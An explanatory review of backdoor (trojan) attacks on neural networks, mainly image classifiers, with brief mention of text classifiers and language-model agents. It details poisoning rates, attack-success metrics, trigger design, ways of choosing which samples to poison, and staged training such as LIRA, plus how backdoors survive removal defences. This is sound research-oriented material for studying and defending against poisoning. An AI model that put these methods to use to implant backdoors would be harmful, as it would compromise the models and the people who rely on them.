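# How training choices strengthen neural network backdoors, and how those backdoors fare against defences

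## What a neural network backdoor is and how its strength is measured

A neural network backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model learns and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a faint image blended over the whole picture, a slight geometric warp or, in text, a phrase. When the trigger is present, the model gives an output that an attacker chose beforehand. Otherwise it performs about as well as a comparable model without a backdoor, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect one.

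Most of the research uses image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began this work in *BadNets* with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in a corner of each copy, changed its label to a digit they chose, and added the copies to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of images with the brightened pixels.

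The method also worked on a detector of US traffic signs. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three resulting networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

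One can picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that overrides the answer when it detects the trigger. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer fixes the architecture, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer devoted to the trigger. In the sign detector they found no such filters, but some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

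### Poisoned examples and their labels

A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker has altered so that the model learns the backdoor. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, here "speed limit". A source class is a true class whose inputs the attacker wants misclassified when they carry the trigger, here "stop". Many experiments use an all-to-one attack, in which every class except the target is a source class. In an all-to-X attack, one trigger makes the model assign inputs from different groups of source classes to X different target classes.

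The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, also define a per-class rate, which can be very different. For example, CIFAR-10, a benchmark used in many published results, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so an overall rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned images. If all of them carry the label of one target class, which originally held 5,000 images, they make up half of that class when the attacker altered images already in it, or a third when the attacker relabelled images from other classes.

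Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as BadNets did. It works well, but anyone who looks at a poisoned image can see that its label is wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that finding such images takes little effort. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the 50,000 by how badly their labels fitted the classifier's predictions. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

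Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so the attacker may alter only images that already belong to the target class, which limits the poisoning rate. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran their clean-label attacks at up to 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 but at no more than 0.7% on CIFAR-100, where each class holds only 1% of the images. Clean-label backdoors are also harder for the network to learn. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images without changing them further, the attack failed, passing 50% success for only one class even at 25% poisoning. The network can classify a picture labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so it doesn't need to learn the trigger. To fix this, they distorted the images slightly so that the object was harder to recognise and the trigger more useful.

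Some attacks change only the labels of the training images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced one called FLIP, which changes 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%. The trained network classified 99.7% of triggered source-class images as the target class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

### What the training loss rewards

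Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a total penalty for wrong predictions on the training set. With poisoned data, that total splits into two parts:

L(θ) = Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T(x)), t)

Here θ denotes the network's weights, f<sub>θ</sub>(x) its prediction on image x, y the correct label, T(x) the image with the trigger added, t the target class, and ℓ the penalty on a single example. The clean term is small when the network gives ordinary images their true labels, and the poisoned term is small when it gives triggered images the target class.

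In dirty-label poisoning, the clean and poisoned loss terms conflict over every feature of the image except the trigger. The network must label a stop sign "stop" to lower the clean term, but "speed limit" to lower the poisoned term when the sign carries the trigger. It can lower both terms by memorising individual images or by using the trigger to tell the two cases apart, but only using the trigger helps on images it has never seen. In clean-label poisoning, the terms don't conflict in this way, because recognising the object lowers both.

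When the victim runs an ordinary training procedure, the share of poisoned examples sets the nominal weight of the poisoned term in the loss, so poisoning 5% of the examples gives that term 5% of the weight. Its real influence can be larger because, as Turner and colleagues note, common loss functions give more weight to examples the network currently gets wrong, which include mislabelled images until the network learns the trigger. An attacker with access to the loss can set the weight directly. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) treats the main job and the backdoor as two tasks for one network, combines their losses in a weighted sum, and sets the coefficients during training.

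### Three attackers

An attacker may control only the training data, the whole training run, or the finished model, and this determines which training choices are available. Published results mix these three cases.

An attacker with access only to the data contributes poisoned examples, choosing the trigger, which images to alter, how many and, if the attacker can control labelling, their labels. The victim chooses the learning rate, the length of training and the loss function. Such an attack can still succeed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition networks on the assumption that the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned images added to roughly 600,000 clean ones, less than 0.01% of the total, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the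 time. Other data-only attackers train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model, to help choose their poisoned examples. FLIP uses this method to select its label changes.

In BadNets, the attacker controls the whole training run. A customer sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The trainer may poison any number of examples and may also set the learning rate, the batch size, the loss function and the order of the training stages. Gu and colleagues made little use of this freedom, though for some digit pairs they had to change the learning rate and batch size before training converged. The attacker in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* controls only the code that computes the loss in a shared library, and influences training without seeing the victim's data or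 weights.

The third attacker starts from a finished model and makes no training choices. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that edits the weights of a pre-trained network directly, without further training or access to the training data. Inspecting the data cannot reveal the backdoor, because the attack adds no poisoned examples.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks, which lists control of training data, source code and the model separately. These distinctions matter when reading a results table. An attack that optimises its trigger and the network's weights together may beat a simple patch because its attacker had more access. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who can only upload images could do.

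### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers appear in nearly every paper. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen output. For an all-to-one attack the usual definition leaves out images that already belong to the target class:

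ASR = (triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered images from other classes)

In the CIFAR-10 example, 2,500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. The evaluator sets aside the 1,000 that belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the remaining 9,000. If the model assigns 8,700 of them to the target class, the ASR is 8,700 ÷ 9,000, or 96.7%.

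Leaving out the target class matters most when an attack is weak. A perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 0% under this definition, but 10% if the 1,000 target-class images were included. Definitions vary, however. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers the whole test set, so small differences in scores between papers may come from the denominator alone.

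Even with the correct denominator, a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero, because it sometimes makes mistakes. Dey and Islam trained networks on clean labels and then showed them triggered images. The networks classified 0.1% of trucks as "deer" and 6.1% of dogs as "cat". An ASR of 6% is therefore clear evidence of a backdoor for the truck pair but no evidence of one for the dog pair. Their test covered only the 1,000 images of the chosen source class, which is the natural denominator for a source-specific attack, where the trigger works only on inputs from chosen classes.

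A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. In the worked example, the model did not assign 300 images to the target class, but it may have assigned some of them to a different wrong class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Robust accuracy and ASR add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to other wrong classes.

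Clean accuracy must also be compared with that of a model without a backdoor that has the same design and training. In experiments by Tajalli and colleagues, a clean network reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10, and a network with a BadNets patch backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate reached 94.5%, a difference of about 20 test images in 10,000. A buyer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to reject the backdoored network.

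### What a "stronger" backdoor can mean

Researchers who report a stronger backdoor may mean any of four things. Most commonly, they mean a high ASR at a low poisoning rate. In CIFAR-10 tests by Tajalli and colleagues, the BadNets patch kept an ASR of 100% when the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.3% (150 images), while the ASR of a trigger blended over the whole picture fell from 99.8% to 94.8%. On Imagenette, a small set of higher-resolution photographs, the same reduction in poisoning rate lowered the patch's ASR from 100% to 86.7%, so a ranking on one dataset may not hold on another.

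A more selective backdoor responds to the exact trigger on the intended source classes, and to little else. Chen and colleagues wanted a particular pair of glasses to activate the backdoor and a different pair not to. ASR alone does not measure selectivity, so researchers also need to measure how often the model assigns inputs to the target class when the trigger is only similar to the real one, or when the true class is not one the attacker chose.

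Lower detectability is harder to establish, because no finite set of tests rules out every way of finding a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues measured three properties of ten attacks: how much they change the image, how far triggered images separate from clean ones in the network's internal representations, and how concentrated the backdoor is in particular channels or weights. No family of attacks was inconspicuous on all three measures. Attacks that warp images keep them looking natural but can leave clear traces inside the network. Clean-label attacks tended to leave small traces in the weights and large ones in the image. Calling a backdoor stealthy because its trigger is invisible therefore accounts only for the change to the image.

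A backdoor is persistent if it survives later training or an attempt to remove it. In an early example, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US sign detector on Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network derived from a clean detector scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still reduced accuracy, but the attacker could no longer choose the network's answer.

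A single ASR reading after removal is not enough to measure a backdoor's persistence. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) retrained models that standard removal methods had brought down to a very low ASR. The retraining lasted five epochs (passes through the data) and used 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. Average ASR rose again to about 82% and 85% for two of the best removal methods. Clean models still had a low ASR after the same retraining, which suggests that the removal methods had suppressed the backdoor but left much of it in the weights.

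These four kinds of strength can conflict with one another and with clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues made their Swedish backdoor more damaging by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. At twentyfold amplification, accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell from 74.9% to 68.3%, a drop that a careful user would notice.

A high ASR tends to make a backdoor easier to detect. Riaz and Yu (2026) found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that the signals that four detectors rely on weaken as ASR falls. A weak signal can also mean that the attack hardly worked. One attack in the study by Tajalli and colleagues, which reduces the number of colours in an image, had an ASR of only 1% on Imagenette at a 0.3% poisoning rate. A detectability score is therefore almost meaningless without the ASR.

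A higher poisoning rate does not always make a backdoor more persistent either. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on a small clean dataset and found that the ASR afterwards first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. In one clean-label attack they examined closely, the network poisoned at a 5% rate already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to change. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning probably moved the weights further. When the poisoning rate is not a factor, initially stronger backdoors do seem to persist better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, after harmless further training of language-model agents, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar initial strength, survival depended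 on whether the new training reinforced the backdoor or eroded it.

### Where defences act

Before training, a defender can search the dataset for poisoned examples and discard them. During training, they can change the procedure so that the network does not learn the link between the trigger and the target class. After training, they can test the model for a backdoor, try to remove the backdoor, or screen the model's inputs during use.

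The stages at which a defender can act depend on who trained the model. Guo and colleagues point out that a customer who receives a finished model from an outside trainer can act only after training. An owner who trains a model on data from strangers can act at all three stages.

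## How many examples are poisoned, and which ones

A few poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor because a trigger is much easier to learn than an object. Cats come in many colours and poses, but a patch trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, always comes with the target label and appears nowhere else in the training set. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a patch to 20 randomly chosen images of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (a poisoning rate of 0.04%) and changed their labels to the target class. The trained networks assigned 81% of triggered test images to that class.

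The number of poisoned images needed varies widely between experiments. In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also put a BadNets patch on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Their ASR was 0.9% with 27 poisoned images, 1.7% with 54, 63% with 108 and 89% with 432. Yang and colleagues needed far fewer images, presumably because their patch, network and training settings were different. A defender therefore can't treat the smallest successful poisoning rate in one paper as a safe limit.

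### Trigger size, position and colour

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers to find which properties of an attack matter most. They used transfer learning, which starts with a network already trained on other images and updates only some of its layers. Their patches were squares with sides 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side length, in five positions and three colours, and their poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%.

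The size of the patch mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one CIFAR-10 comparison at a 1% rate, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the ASR from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest patch, poisoning more images often made little difference. Triggers that slightly change the whole image needed more poisoned examples than patches did. At a 2% rate, the patch reached an ASR of 99%, an invisible perturbation 90% and a geometric warp 59%. At 0.5%, the perturbation reached at most 50% and the warp 12%.

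No patch position or colour worked best on every dataset. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small patches worked worst in the middle of the image, where they overlap the object. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of photographs in which objects are often off-centre, the middle worked best. A black patch in the corner of a digit image had little effect because the background is already black.

Abad and colleagues also concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. Their evidence comes mainly from AlexNet, an older image network. Its ASR was close to zero when only the last layer could change, and rose when more layers could. This shows that a backdoor needs enough adjustable weights, but it doesn't directly compare training from scratch with fine-tuning across all their networks.

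### The TrojAI experiments

In an earlier study, *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) presented a tool for producing backdoored models in bulk and tried it on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They added a trigger to images of the digit 4 and relabelled them as 5. They varied the training settings as well as the trigger, training 15 networks for each of the 144 combinations of six poisoning rates, two trigger shapes, fixed or moving positions, rotated or upright triggers, and three batch sizes, for a total of 2,160 networks.

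The poisoning rates ran from 5% to 50%. Karra and colleagues describe them as percentages of the dataset, but only about a tenth of MNIST images are 4s, so the rates are probably percentages of the 4s. In that case, the lowest rate is about 0.5% of the whole training set.

They counted a network as usable if it scored at least 95% on both clean and triggered images. (On triggered images, the correct answer was the attacker's.) With a fixed trigger, nearly every network passed. With a trigger that moved from image to image, the number of usable networks fell steeply as the poisoning rate rose. These are the totals for an upright trigger shaped like a reversed letter lambda:

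| Poisoning rate | Fixed position: usable networks out of 45 | Moving position: usable networks out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 41 |
| 10% | 45 | 36 |
| 20% | 45 | 26 |
| 30% | 44 | 17 |
| 40% | 38 | 8 |
| 50% | 43 | 6 |

The second trigger, a random pattern of squares, did better, with 29 of 45 networks usable at 50% poisoning when it moved. Karra and colleagues do not explain the fall. A likely reason is that a moving trigger is harder to recognise, and when a network misses it, the poisoned image is in effect an ordinary 4 labelled 5. When half of the 4s carry that label, these misses reduce accuracy on clean 4s more.

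Batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each weight update, affected how long the networks trained but not how strong the backdoor was. Training took an average of 14.1 epochs with batches of 16 and 17.9 with batches of 64, and accuracy on triggered images was statistically similar. Karra and colleagues suggest that small batches help because poisoned images make up a larger share of them, but on average the share is the same at any batch size. The networks with batches of 16 also made about three times as many updates in total, despite training for fewer epochs.

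Karra and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, a detector based on trigger inversion, on the usable networks. It flagged only about 18% of them (19.6% of those with fixed triggers and 14.1% of those with moving reversed lambdas). The researchers do not report how often it flagged clean networks, so the 18% may include false alarms. The trigger also affected only one source class, which makes this a hard test for a method that looks for a change affecting many inputs.

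### Triggers that look different in use

A trigger that stays in one place during training is easy to learn but may fail if it appears elsewhere at test time. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that moving a patch by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The appearance of a trigger on a real object also changes with lighting, distance and image compression, so it may not work as well in use as it did in training.

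In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a trigger's intensity differs between training and testing. They define intensity as how much the trigger changes the image, for example through its size or opacity. They trained networks on triggers of one intensity and tested them on many others, using seven attacks and four image datasets.

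Networks trained on weak triggers usually responded to stronger ones, but networks trained on strong triggers often failed to respond to weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a fully opaque patch had an ASR of almost 100% on that patch, but 46% when the patch was half transparent. A network trained at 30% opacity had an ASR of 99% at that opacity and 100% on a fully opaque patch. Training on a faint trigger makes the network respond to a weak signal, and a stronger trigger contains more of that signal. Training only on strong triggers doesn't require this sensitivity.

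If the trigger is too faint in training, the network barely learns the backdoor. At 20% opacity, its attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 26% even on opaque patches. A larger trigger also fails if it no longer resembles the small one used in training. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, networks trained on a flower patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of nearly 100% at that width, but about 29% when the flower was 24 pixels wide.

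Mixing intensities gave the most reliable attack. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues' best network trained on a single opacity had a worst-case ASR of 10.6% across all the opacities they tested, compared with 92.8% for a network trained on a mixture of opaque and very faint patches. Their ASR seems to include target-class images, which alone account for about 10%, so the single-opacity attack failed completely in its worst case. They also found that a deliberate mismatch in intensity can make some detectors less reliable.

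Physical tests followed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues photographed stickers and tinted plastic sheets and tested the photographs on networks trained with digital triggers. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the one used in training and failed when it was weaker, though success rates were generally lower than in digital tests.

### Choosing which images to poison

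Most attacks choose the images to poison at random, but some images contribute much more to the backdoor than others. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this by counting forgetting events, which occur when a network gives a training example its assigned label at one step and a different label at the next. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network never forgot 66% of the poisoned images, forgot 17% once and 17% at least twice.

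They then removed poisoned images from the training set, starting with those the network never forgot. Removing up to 40% of the poisoned images hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR fell rapidly once they had removed more than 60% and began removing the forgettable images. When they removed poisoned images at random instead, the ASR fell from the start. Most of the unforgettable images were redundant because the network had already learned the trigger from other poisoned images.

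Xia and colleagues built a filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS) on this result. The attacker starts with a random set of poisoned images, trains a surrogate model on the poisoned data and counts forgetting events. The attacker then swaps the images that had the fewest events for new random ones and repeats the process. Repetition matters because each round tests only a small part of the dataset. Poisoning more images at once doesn't solve this, because the network then learns the trigger so easily that it forgets hardly any of the extra images.

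On CIFAR-10, FUS raised the ASR from 87.6% to 92.1% at a 1% poisoning rate, and from 97.0% to 99.1% at 3.5%. When the surrogate matched the victim's model, FUS needed 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random choice to reach the same ASR. FUS favoured classes that resemble the target, but Xia and colleagues found that random images with the same mix of classes did no better than ordinary random ones, so this preference alone does not explain the gain.

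Zhu and colleagues replaced the random refills with a search over the whole dataset. Their learnable strategy uses a mask m, a list with one entry per training image, where m<sub>i</sub> = 1 means that the attacker poisons image i and m<sub>i</sub> = 0 means that it stays clean. The mask and the weights θ of a surrogate model pull the same loss in opposite directions:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>m</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [(1 − m<sub>i</sub>) ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>) + m<sub>i</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T(x<sub>i</sub>)), t)]

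Here N is the number of training images, and the other symbols are the same as in the training loss above. Training the surrogate lowers the loss, and changing the mask raises it as far as possible. In practice the two steps alternate. The surrogate trains for one epoch on the current selection, and then the method picks, within each class except the target, the images whose loss would rise most if they were poisoned. The total number picked is fixed, and each of these classes contributes the same share. The idea is that a network that has learned the backdoor from difficult images will also apply it to easier ones.

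Zhu and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, with a smaller network as surrogate and a larger one of the same family as victim:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR, random choice | ASR, FUS | ASR, learnable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.054% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| BadNets patch | 0.216% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| BadNets patch | 0.864% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
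| Blended image | 0.216% | 50.7% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Blended image | 0.864% | 89.5% | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| Wave pattern, clean-label | 0.216% | 12.0% | 16.1% | 32.7% |
| Wave pattern, clean-label | 0.864% | 36.5% | 47.0% | 65.8% |

For the patch trigger, selecting which images to poison helped most at intermediate poisoning rates. With 27 poisoned images, the network had too little information to learn the trigger whichever images the attacker chose, and with 432, random choice already worked well.

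The two strategies select different kinds of images. FUS keeps images that the network tends to forget, whereas the images from the learnable strategy had few forgetting events and the surrogate could easily recognise their true classes. The formula favours such images because "difficult" here means difficult to relabel, and an image that is clearly a truck has a low loss with its own label and a high loss with a wrong one.

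Yang and colleagues argue against scoring images one by one, because the highest-scoring images may all resemble each other. They used a public pretrained network to describe every image outside the target class, grouped the images into as many clusters as they planned to poison, and took the image nearest the centre of each cluster. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 98.3%, against 81.2% for random choice, 86.1% for FUS and 91.1% for the best of the other methods they tested. They did not test the learnable strategy. A method that also covered the outliers reached only about 51%, so the chosen images need to be typical as well as varied.

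The choice of which examples to poison also matters in language models. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found attack success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned. They attribute this partly to interactions between examples, since two similar examples may add little to each other while two weak ones may work well together. A defender who tests only random selections can therefore badly underestimate the worst case.

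### When the labels stay correct

Selection matters more in clean-label attacks than in dirty-label ones. At a 0.864% poisoning rate, Zhu and colleagues found that the learnable strategy raised the attack success rate by 2 percentage points for the dirty-label patch and by 29 for the clean-label wave pattern. The network can often classify a correctly labelled example without the trigger, so the attacker gains by choosing examples whose content is a poor guide to their class.

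Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested ways of choosing which texts to poison in film-review and hate-speech datasets. They trained a surrogate classifier on the clean texts. Their "Minimum" strategy poisons the texts in the target class for which the surrogate gives the correct label the lowest probability, many of which it misclassifies. They compared this strategy with random selection at a 2% poisoning rate, across all 48 combinations of four networks, three datasets and four kinds of trigger.

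Choosing which texts to poison with Minimum rather than at random raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 42.2% to 67.7%. Two variants that chose texts near the 50% mark reached 55.2% and 53.1%. For one network on long film reviews, with an inserted sentence as the trigger, Minimum raised the ASR from 10% to 62%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

The average somewhat overstates the benefit. In six of the 48 combinations, the randomly poisoned network had an ASR of zero and a clean accuracy of either 49.9% or 86.0%, which suggests that it had failed to train and gave every text the same label. Without those six, the average ASR is 48.2% for random choice and 67.7% for Minimum, so a gain of about 20 points remains. Counting ties, Minimum had the highest ASR in only 24 of the 48 combinations, and random choice had the highest in 8.

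*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes earlier image research in which attackers also chose examples that are hard for the network to classify. According to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), attacks on malware detectors can work better when the attacker poisons harmless files that resemble malware.

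### Surrogates and filtering

Every method above except random choice assumes the attacker can read the training set, or at least a large pool of candidates. Someone who contributes a few photographs to a public collection can choose only among their own. FUS, the learnable strategy and Minimum also need a surrogate model, and the examples that are useful against it must also be useful against the victim's model.

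Examples selected with one network seem to work well enough on related networks. Images that Xia and colleagues selected with one network also worked better than random ones on others, and with different optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates. On CIFAR-10, selection reduced the number of poisoned images needed by 14% to 59%. Kirci and Gursoy found that selection clearly failed to transfer between less similar networks. When the victim was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on long film reviews, texts chosen by another transformer gave an ASR of about 90%. Texts chosen by an LSTM, an older, smaller kind of network, gave 5%, which is no better than random choice. The clustering method of Yang and colleagues doesn't need a surrogate trained on the task, but its ASR still fell from 98% to 90% when the victim was a small transformer instead of the usual convolutional network.

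Selected examples may be easier to filter out than random ones, but there is little evidence on this. Zhu and colleagues tested six defences against four attacks. After the defences were applied, the learnable strategy had a higher ASR than random choice in 22 of the 24 comparisons. However, its ASR was usually higher before the defences too, and none of the six filters the data before training. *A Set of Generalized Components* notes that work on selection has largely overlooked its effect on stealth.

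Selecting which examples to poison could make them easier to find. The learnable strategy tends to select images that clearly belong to their true class, so the relabelled copies should stand out more in the kind of ranking that Turner and colleagues used to find mislabelled images. Minimum picks texts whose correct labels a classifier rates as most doubtful, so a reviewer who starts with doubtful labels would reach them early. But the labels are correct, so the reviewer would have to notice the trigger. Good selection also leaves fewer poisoned examples to find, about half as many in the best results of Xia and colleagues.

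## Warm-up phases and staged training

An attacker who controls the whole training run can choose which poisoned examples the network sees and when it sees them. Several published attacks divide training into stages, and their papers credit the stages with part of the backdoor's strength. But these attacks also use more elaborate triggers than a plain patch, so it is hard to tell how much the stages contribute.

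### Three meanings of "warm-up"

Learning-rate warm-up is a common training technique that starts the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, near zero and raises it to its full value early in training. It could affect a backdoor because networks learn simple triggers early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs for all nine attacks tested. Small early steps would slow the learning of both the trigger and everything else, so the net effect is unclear.

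Clean warm-up means training on clean data first and adding the poisoned examples later, when the network can already recognise the classes. A dirty-label poisoned example then has a high loss, because the network confidently predicts its true label rather than the attacker's, so it should cause large weight updates. A clean-label poisoned example has a low loss from the start, so it should cause only small ones. Clean warm-up should therefore suit dirty-label attacks better than clean-label ones, though this prediction is based on the loss function rather than on measurements.

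Trigger warm-up is a stage in which the attacker searches for a trigger that works well on the network, before training the network to respond to it. Warm-up could produce a high attack success rate (ASR) from a much fainter trigger, but it requires access to the model or a good surrogate.

Defenders also use warm-up stages. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), for example, uses one to help keep poisoned images out of the training set.

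### LIRA: learning the trigger and the classifier together

Most earlier attackers chose a trigger and then trained a classifier on it. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) trained the two together. Its trigger comes from a generator, a second network that produces a different faint pattern to add to each image. The triggered image is T<sub>ξ</sub>(x) = x + g<sub>ξ</sub>(x), where ξ denotes the generator's weights and g<sub>ξ</sub>(x) the pattern for image x. No pixel may change by more than a small fixed limit.

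For an all-to-one attack with target class t, the joint objective is:

min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [α ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>) + β ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T<sub>ξ*(θ)</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)), t)]

where ξ*(θ) = argmin<sub>ξ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T<sub>ξ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)), t)

The first line is the usual sum of a clean and a poisoned loss term, weighted by α and β. The second line defines the trigger as the one that works best on the current classifier. The best trigger changes whenever the classifier does, which makes the problem hard to solve directly.

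Doan and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of training generative adversarial networks, in which two networks also train in alternation. If every update to one network immediately changes the other, training can take longer or get stuck. For instance, the poisoned loss may fall to zero very quickly while the classifier is still poor at ordinary images and improves only slowly.

The first stage of LIRA therefore updates the trigger generator only once per epoch. During each epoch, the classifier trains on clean images and on triggered images from a fixed generator, while a copy of the generator trains against the changing classifier. The copy replaces the generator at the end of the epoch. According to the *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, this stage takes up 50 of the 1,000 training epochs.

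In the second stage, the generator is frozen and only the classifier trains, still on both clean and triggered images, to recover clean accuracy. On MNIST, the first stage was enough, and the classifier matched a clean one after several epochs. The first stage fell short on the other datasets, probably because even a clean classifier needs hundreds of epochs there, compared with two or three on MNIST. LIRA's first stage is a trigger warm-up rather than a clean one, since the classifier sees triggered images from the first update.

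Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet, an attack by Nguyen and Tran (2021) whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. They tested all-to-one attacks and also all-to-all attacks, in which the label of each class shifts to the next class:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, WaNet / LIRA | All-to-one ASR, WaNet / LIRA | All-to-all ASR, WaNet / LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% / 99% | 99% / 100% | 95% / 99% |
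| CIFAR-10 | 94% / 94% | 99% / 100% | 93% / 94% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99% / 99% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57% / 58% | 99% / 100% | 58% / 59% |

The clean accuracies are from the all-to-one tests. WaNet's all-to-one ASR was already close to 100%, so LIRA had little room to improve. The low all-to-all figures on Tiny-ImageNet are probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to the trigger. The network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next class, and it classifies only 58% of clean images correctly.

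LIRA's larger advantage is that its trigger is harder to see. Forty people who knew how the attack worked judged 50 traffic-sign images, half of which contained the trigger. They were wrong 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 28.0% for WaNet. The WaNet figure also appears in Nguyen and Tran's paper, so different people probably judged the two attacks.

The experiments don't show whether the stages matter. Doan and colleagues varied the balance between α and β, the limit on pixel changes and the design of the generator, and found that LIRA worked well across a wide range of choices, but they did not remove either stage. They say that clean accuracy is poor without the second stage, but give no figures. LIRA differs from WaNet in both trigger and staging, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of staging. A better test would be to train a new classifier from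 scratch on triggers from LIRA's finished generator. If that classifier did equally well, the benefit would come from the trigger, and the joint first stage would matter only for finding it.

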